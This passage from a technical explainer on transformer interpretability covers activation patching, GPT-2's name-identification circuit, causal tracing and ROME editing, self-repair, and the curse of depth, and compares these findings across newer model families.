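If the third run gives "Paris", the copied activation was enough to restore the answer. Researchers repeat the third run for every head, MLP or state. A common measure is the logit difference $D$, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", scaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

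$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Probabilities are a less even measure. With two candidates, increasing $D$ from 0 to 4 raises the right answer's probability from 50% to 98%, but increasing it from 4 to 8 adds less than two percentage points.

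Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, while replacing it with a corrupted one tests whether the clean activation is necessary. The results can differ if either of two heads can supply the answer alone, because restoring one repairs the output but corrupting one leaves the output unchanged.

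### How GPT-2 Small chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the correct answer is the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". GPT-2 Small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference between the two logits is 3.56.

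The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its direct route to one later component. They took the replacements from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. They first found the heads that directly change the logits, then the heads that change where those heads attend, and so on. They ended up with 26 attention heads that form a circuit, a subset of components that carries out the task. The table counts blocks from 1.

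| Blocks | Heads | Token where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 3 duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | This name occurred before, and where |
| 3, 5 | 2 previous-token heads | "went" | The word before this one was "John" |
| 6, 7 | 4 induction heads | Second "John" | The same as the duplicate-token heads, found by attending to "went" |
| 8, 9 | 4 S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Which name and position to avoid |
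| 10, 11 | 3 name movers | Final "to" | "Mary", copied from where it occurred |
| 11, 12 | 2 negative name movers | Final "to" | A vector that lowers the score of "Mary" |
| 10–12 | 8 backup name movers | Final "to" | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on a position, not a name. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so on average GPT-2 gave "John" the higher logit. Reversing only the name information lowered the difference to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16.

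To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. The logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. This figure covers only the choice between the two names, because the averages preserve information such as the sentence's grammar. The MLPs also kept working normally, and GPT-2 could not do the task without the MLPs after block 1.

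The circuit isn't complete either. A search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. GPT-2 must therefore have other ways to reach the answer.

### What the usual curves would miss

Suppose a researcher who didn't know about this circuit plotted the norm, CKA and logit lens curves for the same sentences. We can use the circuit to predict roughly what the curves would look like.

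The norm would grow with depth, as it does on other text. Swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout a sentence reverses the answer, but the norm would follow nearly the same curve across layers, because the name-mover heads would copy a different vector of probably similar length.

CKA between neighbouring states would be high, as usual. It might drop around block 10, where the name movers write the answer at the last token. But a drop would not show which name they copied, or that the S-inhibition heads had already determined that choice.

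The logit lens would reveal more. At the last token, it should show "Mary" becoming more likely than "John" in blocks 10 and 11, perhaps followed by a dip caused by the negative name movers. It would show little of the earlier steps, because at the second "John" it predicts the word after "John", such as "gave", and these predictions needn't reveal that the name is a repeat. A researcher could easily conclude that GPT-2 starts choosing between the names in block 10, although most of the computation behind that choice happens earlier.

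### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of each fact's subject, then restored one clean state at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. Liu and colleagues later used the same method for their Space Needle test on Pythia-12B.

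Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 (block 15 or 16, depending on where the count starts). Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored states while keeping the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the effect of those states must depend on later MLPs.

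Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the last token. The norm curve does not indicate either step, because the steady growth that Heimersheim and Turner measured continues throughout these layers.

However, the peak depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. With noise, the peak was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into conditions that never occur in normal use, which can break its usual mechanisms. Noise also destroys information the two subjects share, such as being landmarks in European capitals, so the two tests measure partly different things. Both tests restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time, which gives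 a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of restoring single layers.

### Is the peak the best place to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tested their conclusion by editing GPT-2 XL's weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix of one MLP as a store of facts and changes it so that the model gives a new answer about a subject, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. On a standard test, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, which seemed to confirm that the middle MLPs store facts.

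*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit works best for each fact. The main experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model knew. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. In most layers it was about zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. A repeat with GPT-2 XL supported the same conclusion.

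ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing a fact, where it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information about the answer is present during a run, which may not be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues' finding therefore counts more against choosing an editing layer by its tracing effect than against the idea that middle MLPs recall facts.

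Later work has mostly supported Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found the same weak link between tracing and editing success in more models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words, and compared averages for each layer instead of individual facts. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another.

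Successful edits are also weak evidence about location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example in which the best possible edits at random places changed a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. Neither ROME's success nor its mismatch with tracing is therefore strong evidence about where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

### Self-repair

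When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Because of this self-repair, a component with a large role can have a small ablation effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a somewhat larger drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

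Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the right answer's logit. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers remove the head and let later components respond. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

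In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention sublayers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it recalled facts. When the removed sublayer was in the middle layers, later components made up for about 70% of the loss. Some attention sublayers contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the reason models learn to repair themselves.

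Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text too, when they removed single heads from several models, including GPT-2. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. The final LayerNorm alone made up for roughly 30% of a removed head's direct effect. Removing a head often shortens the final state vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. If the length falls from 100 to 98, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, even if no other component's output changes.

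Later components can contribute more than this to the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from changes in other heads and MLPs. The rest came from normalisation and from weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the answer's score.

Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on only when they are needed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that components that seem to compensate were opposing the removed signal all along, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. They tested this by gradually weakening the signal. If a component switches on, its response should change suddenly at some point, but if it always opposes the signal, its response should follow a straight line as the signal weakens. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the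 ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence that those seven always oppose it, but the other three could work differently.

Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup head can look exactly like an irrelevant one while the rest of the model is intact. Finding it requires removing the main heads and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. On the name task, this method distinguished backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

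Self-repair also makes negative results hard to interpret. D'Souza selected units in GPT-2 Small whose activations differed between stereotyped and other sentences, or that helped a probe tell them apart. Removing these units barely changed how likely the model was to produce stereotypes. The units may have been irrelevant, or other parts of the model may have compensated.

### Why an average leaves the computation open

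**The computation differs from token to token.** In the name task, some heads act at the second "John" and others at the last word. Suppose a block turns one token's state by 60° and the other 14 tokens' states by 10°. The average is about 13°, the same as if the block had turned every state by 13°. Averaging over positions also limits methods for finding circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) recovers several heads of GPT-2 Small's name circuit, but its method can't show which tokens they act at. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that circuits which distinguish positions did better on this task in Llama-3-8B than circuits which don't.

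**A similarity score can stay the same while the answer changes.** Suppose the state is (1, 0) when the answer is "Mary" and (0, 1) when it is "John", and a block swaps the two coordinates. Every answer is now wrong, but CKA between the states before and after the block is 1, and no norm has changed.

**Different mechanisms can give the same curve.** When GPT-2 Small's name mover heads are removed, backup heads replace them and the logit difference stays almost the same. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that even with no heads removed, the model uses subtly different circuits for "Mary and John" and "John and Mary".

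**The choice of text can create a pattern.** If the answer were always the first name in the sentence, a head that copied the first name would seem to solve the task. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using both name orders. Causal tracing results also depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. In GPT-J, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks in layers 2–4 for rules written as formulas or descriptions, but in layers 13–15 for examples of the same rules.

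### What would support "layer L does X"?

Take the claim that blocks 8 and 9 of GPT-2 Small pass on which name to avoid. If the claim started from a bend in a layer-wise curve, a first check would be whether the bend also appears in an untrained copy of the model or in sentences without a repeated name. If it does, the bend isn't specific to this task. The claim would then need interventions that rule out other explanations. Wang and colleagues carried out most of them:

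| Test | Explanation it addresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the four S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences without a repeated name | The heads do the same thing in any sentence | The name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John" |
| Replace every other head's output in the same way | Changing any head would have this effect | Only these four strongly affect the answer through the name movers' queries |
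| Insert outputs with reversed information | The replacement merely damages the model | GPT-2 prefers the other name, with a logit difference of −3.16 |
| Add a sentence that repeats "Mary" | The mechanism works however often each name occurs | GPT-2 prefers the wrong name 23% of the time |
| Remove groups of heads from the circuit and the full model | The circuit is the only route to the answer | Some groups affect the two very differently, so other routes exist |

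The reversal is the most convincing result, because random damage would make the model less certain but would not consistently make it choose the other name. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, in sentences of this kind, four of the 24 heads in blocks 8 and 9 act at the last token to pass on the repeated name and its position. Extending the claim to the whole blocks would require evidence about the other 20 heads and both MLPs, and extending it beyond these sentences would require the same tests on ordinary text.

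## Which of these patterns are particular to GPT-2?

Most of the broad patterns in GPT-2's layers also appear in other transformers. Token vectors grow with depth, states in neighbouring layers are similar, and attention heads attend heavily to the first position, a pattern called an attention sink. But the strength of each pattern varies between model families, and GPT-2's attention sink depends on components that many newer models lack.

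### What has changed since 2019?

Sebastian Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* compares GPT-2 with two open models that OpenAI released in 2025. All three models consist of blocks that add attention and feed-forward outputs to a residual stream, but nearly every part inside the blocks has changed. The table lists the main differences and the patterns they could affect.

| GPT-2 | Common choice in 2025–26 | Pattern it could affect | Evidence |
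|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position embeddings | Rotary embeddings | Attention sink, position curve in the states | Models without position embeddings also have sinks; no known test for the curve |
| Shared embedding and unembedding | Often separate | Early logit lens readings, prediction neurons | Pythia has separate matrices and similar prediction neurons; no controlled test for the lens |
| Bias terms throughout | Few or none | Attention sink | Zeroing query biases halves GPT-2's sink, but models without them have sinks |
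| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Norm growth | Norms grow with both; no known test changes only this |
| GELU | Gated MLP | What neurons do | Entropy neurons also occur in gated models |
| Dropout in training | None | Self-repair | A model without dropout also repairs itself |
| At most 1.6 billion parameters, 40 GB of text | Often far more of both | Almost any | Many comparisons of size, but usually with other differences |

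Few of these tests changed one design choice and kept everything else the same. GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 differ in every row of the table, so comparing them can't show which design choice explains a difference between them. Agreement between newer model families can also mislead, because many share nearly the same design. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports, finds that turning Llama's code into Qwen3's takes two added lines and two altered ones, plus an optional setting. Finding a pattern in both Llama and Qwen3 is therefore weak evidence that transformers in general have it.

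Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) uses rotary embeddings, which rotate each head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Rotary embeddings add nothing to state 0, so in models that use them, a winding curve of positions like the one in GPT-2's middle blocks would have to come from a different source.

The query bias in GPT-2 Small contributes to the sink by favouring the first position. The key bias has no effect on attention weights, because it adds the same amount to a token's score for every earlier position and the softmax cancels it. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes dropping the query, key and value biases of Qwen2, while gpt-oss still has attention biases. gpt-oss also has a learned number $b$ for each head, which adds $e^b$ to the softmax denominator. With $b = 0$, this is the modified softmax that greatly weakened the sink in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models.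 If the same explanation holds for gpt-oss, its sinks at the first position should be weaker.

The shared embedding matrix could matter most when reading early states, because decoding state 0 with GPT-2's unembedding mostly returns the input token. Alibaba chose separate matrices for Qwen after preliminary experiments, according to *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers, but only the 4B model shares one matrix. Applying the logit lens to both would be an easy first test, although they also differ in size.

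RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. LayerNorm turns (2, 4, 6) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), while RMSNorm gives (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). Adding 10 to every coordinate changes RMSNorm's output but not LayerNorm's. Newer models that use RMSNorm can therefore store information in a vector's mean, which LayerNorm would remove before it reached GPT-2's sublayers.

Gated MLPs change the meaning of a neuron more fundamentally:

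$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(zW)\odot zV\big)W_2$$

A gated neuron has two input directions, each of which produces a number. Its activation is the first number, after passing through Swish (a function similar to GELU), multiplied by the second. If the two numbers are 3 and −2, the activation is about −5.7, while GELU never falls below −0.17. A gated neuron can therefore strongly promote certain tokens in one context and suppress the same tokens in another. Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons into prediction and suppression neurons by their output weights alone, and their method would miss this behavior in gated neurons.

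### What do the later layers of Llama and Qwen do?

In Llama 3.1 70B, updates become much smaller relative to the state around the middle of the network. To find out what the later layers still contribute, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}$$

Here $u_l$ is layer $l$'s normal update and $\bar u_l$ is its update when an earlier layer is skipped. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the updates of later layers much less than skipping an early layer did, but it changed the final predictions about as much.

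Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and ten maths questions, so even rare uses of the late layers should have shown up in that small sample. The late layers therefore seem to refine the prediction for the current token and pass on little that later tokens need.

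Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results, while the pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B was an exception. All its layers made sizeable updates, and the early layers contributed less than the late ones. They also seemed to work largely independently, with the model starting to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40.

Harder questions did not seem to use more layers. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

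$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If three layers have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 1.67, and if their effects are equal, it is 2. The score did not rise when maths problems were harder or when questions combined more facts. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found no increase with difficulty, or in models trained for long written reasoning. In the family stories, however, some large models' correct answers became readable at earlier layers when the chains were short, so the conclusion depends on the task and the measure.

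Larger models may mostly spread similar work over more layers. Linear maps from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to the 14B version worked best between layers at the same relative depth. This finding comes from only one pair of models, but it agrees with Yom Din and colleagues' results for the four GPT-2 sizes.

It is less clear that GPT-2 has the same division between halves. Lad and colleagues deleted GPT-2's blocks at every token position, so their results don't separate effects on the current token from effects on later ones. The norm of GPT-2 XL's state also keeps growing at the same steady rate well into the second half. This means the updates there stay about the same size relative to the state, unless they point more in the state's own direction than earlier updates do. Llama's updates become smaller relative to its state.

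### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes weak late layers to pre-norm, the practice of normalising each sublayer's input. GPT-2 and most newer models use pre-norm. LayerNorm divides by the size of the state, so if the state is twice as long, a given small change to it moves the sublayer's input only half as far. Late blocks, where the state is long, therefore pass small changes on almost unchanged.

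The researchers removed single layers from Llama 2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models and found that many late layers hardly affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. BERT-Large, a post-norm model (one that normalises after adding each sublayer's output), showed the reverse pattern on another test. They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. Late layers mattered more than early ones in the post-norm model, but removing almost any layer after the first did little harm in the pre-norm one. This comparison is the best evidence that pre-norm contributes to late layers having so little effect.

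The claim that late layers do little is less secure. A multiple-choice score isn't affected by changes in probability that leave the chosen answer the same, and Csordás and colleagues found that late layers did change the output probabilities. Sun, Song and colleagues point out that nearly half of Qwen3-8B's layers turn the state by less than 36°. But a layer can stay under 36° and still change the state a lot, because a perpendicular update would have to be 73% as long as the state to turn it that far.

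The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies LayerNorm's output in block $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, which halves it in block 4 and reduces it to 29% in block 12. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71. Ordinary pre-norm models could learn the same factor through their normalisation weights, so the remedy changes how training proceeds without changing what the network can compute.

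Radford and colleagues had already reduced the initial weights of GPT-2's residual layers, a measure related to LayerNorm Scaling. In Sun, Song and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model, a similar initialisation lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04, LayerNorm Scaling lowered it to 25.76, and using both gave 25.80. Smaller initial weights did not prevent large growth later in training, which fits the steep growth in GPT-2 Small.

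Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested the remedy independently. They also tried growing a model during training, by starting with a few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle ones. MIDAS and LIDAS are two ways of choosing which layers to copy. These are their results for 1.7 billion parameters:

| Training | Loss | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning | Depth score |
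|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% | Baseline |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% | Lower |
| Grown with MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% | Higher |
| Grown with LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% | Higher |

LayerNorm Scaling improved the synthetic reasoning score but made the model rely less on late layers, although it was meant to make the model rely on them more. Differences in training length may explain part of the disagreement about loss. Sun, Song and colleagues trained their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens, while Kapl and colleagues trained a model a quarter of that size on 400 billion tokens.

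The grown models end up with the same pre-norm design as the standard model and almost the same loss, but they use their late layers more. Pre-norm alone therefore doesn't determine how a model uses its depth.

*LayerRoPE* reports that this remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, made models worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers. Developers still use LayerNorm Scaling in small models, for example in the training recipe of *IMU-1* (2026).

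The pattern also appears in models trained on proteins. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied seven families of these models in *From Words to Amino Acids*, including some that fill in hidden parts of a sequence instead of predicting the next part. In most of them, skipping late layers had little effect on other positions, and the pattern was usually stronger in larger models. In ESM3, however, the weakest effects came mainly from skipping the earliest layers.

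### The path of the stream in Llama 3.1

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated depth like time and followed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a moving point. For 1,000 short passages, they recorded the last token's state before each attention and MLP sublayer, or 64 states per passage.

Each coordinate's values at neighbouring points had a correlation above 0.8 even in early layers, and the correlation rose with depth. Adding a modest update to an existing state is enough to produce such correlations, though Fernando and Guitchounts found them surprising because nothing in the design gives individual coordinates a fixed meaning. The updates also became longer with depth, which is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' findings if the state grew even faster.

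They also report that neighbouring points shared less information as their correlation rose, which may be an artefact. Their printed formula sums probability densities over pairs of values without multiplying by the size of each grid cell. If the code did the same on a grid that widened with the activations, larger activations alone could have lowered the estimate of shared information.

In a plot of each coordinate's value against its rate of change, the path made an average of 10.7 turns through the network, compared with about zero when the layers were shuffled. This is weaker evidence of organised computation than it seems, because the point moves right whenever the rate is positive and left whenever it is negative, so almost any fluctuating series tends to circle in one direction. A random walk would be a fairer control than shuffled layers.

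In one experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state to other points on a plane defined by its two main directions of variation. After changes in the middle layers, the state tended to return towards its normal path, but after changes at the start or near the end it often did not. This resembles the self-repair in GPT-2. But the test used a single short prompt, and replacing the state also erased most of its other content. A return to the usual path in two dimensions doesn't mean that the model recovered its prediction. They say that Gemma 2 behaved similarly, but they don't show the data.

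### How general is each pattern?

| Pattern | How general | Main evidence or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring states are similar | Across families | Follows largely from adding updates |
| Norm grows with depth | Across most families | 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base, 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B; falls late in some EleutherAI models |
| Middle blocks tolerate deletion | Across most pre-norm families | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen |
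| First position attracts attention | Across most families | Occurs with several position schemes |
| Logit lens gives useful readings | Varies | Works on GPT-2, often fails on BLOOM and OPT |
| Neighbouring layers counteract each other | Varies | In five of seven families tested, but not GPT-2 |
| Updates shrink sharply, relative to the state, near the middle | Varies | Llama 3.1, but not Qwen 3 32B |
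| Last-layer vectors all look alike | Varies even within GPT-2 | Strong in Small and Medium, weak in Large and XL |
| First position embedding and query bias create the sink | GPT-2-specific mechanism | Many models with sinks lack one or both parts |
| Position embeddings leave a curve in the states | Probably specific to learned embeddings | Rotary models add no such vectors |

### Newer designs and closed models

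Some recent models mix layer types, which makes their layer-wise curves harder to interpret. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as repeating three Gated DeltaNet layers, which use an alternative to standard attention, followed by one full-attention layer. OLMo 3 repeats three layers that attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens and one that attends to the whole text. A curve for either model could zigzag every four layers simply because the layer types differ.

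Other designs change what counts as a layer or a residual stream. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes a model from November 2026 that has 24 distinct layers but runs the middle twelve three times. Each pass starts again from the output of layer 6, and only a message carries over from the previous pass. Subtracting consecutive states would therefore give a meaningless update where one pass ends and the next begins. Tencent's Hy4 has four parallel residual streams, so researchers would have to decide whether to measure them separately or together.

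Only the companies that own the largest closed models can run these tests on them. Raschka notes that OpenAI hasn't published complete specifications of the blocks in its recent proprietary models. The largest model Csordás and colleagues tested was Llama 3.1 405B. Their results were similar for all three sizes of Llama, which is some reason to expect the same in larger models of that design. But Qwen 3 32B didn't follow the pattern of the 8B and 14B versions, so results from smaller versions of a model don't always hold for larger ones.
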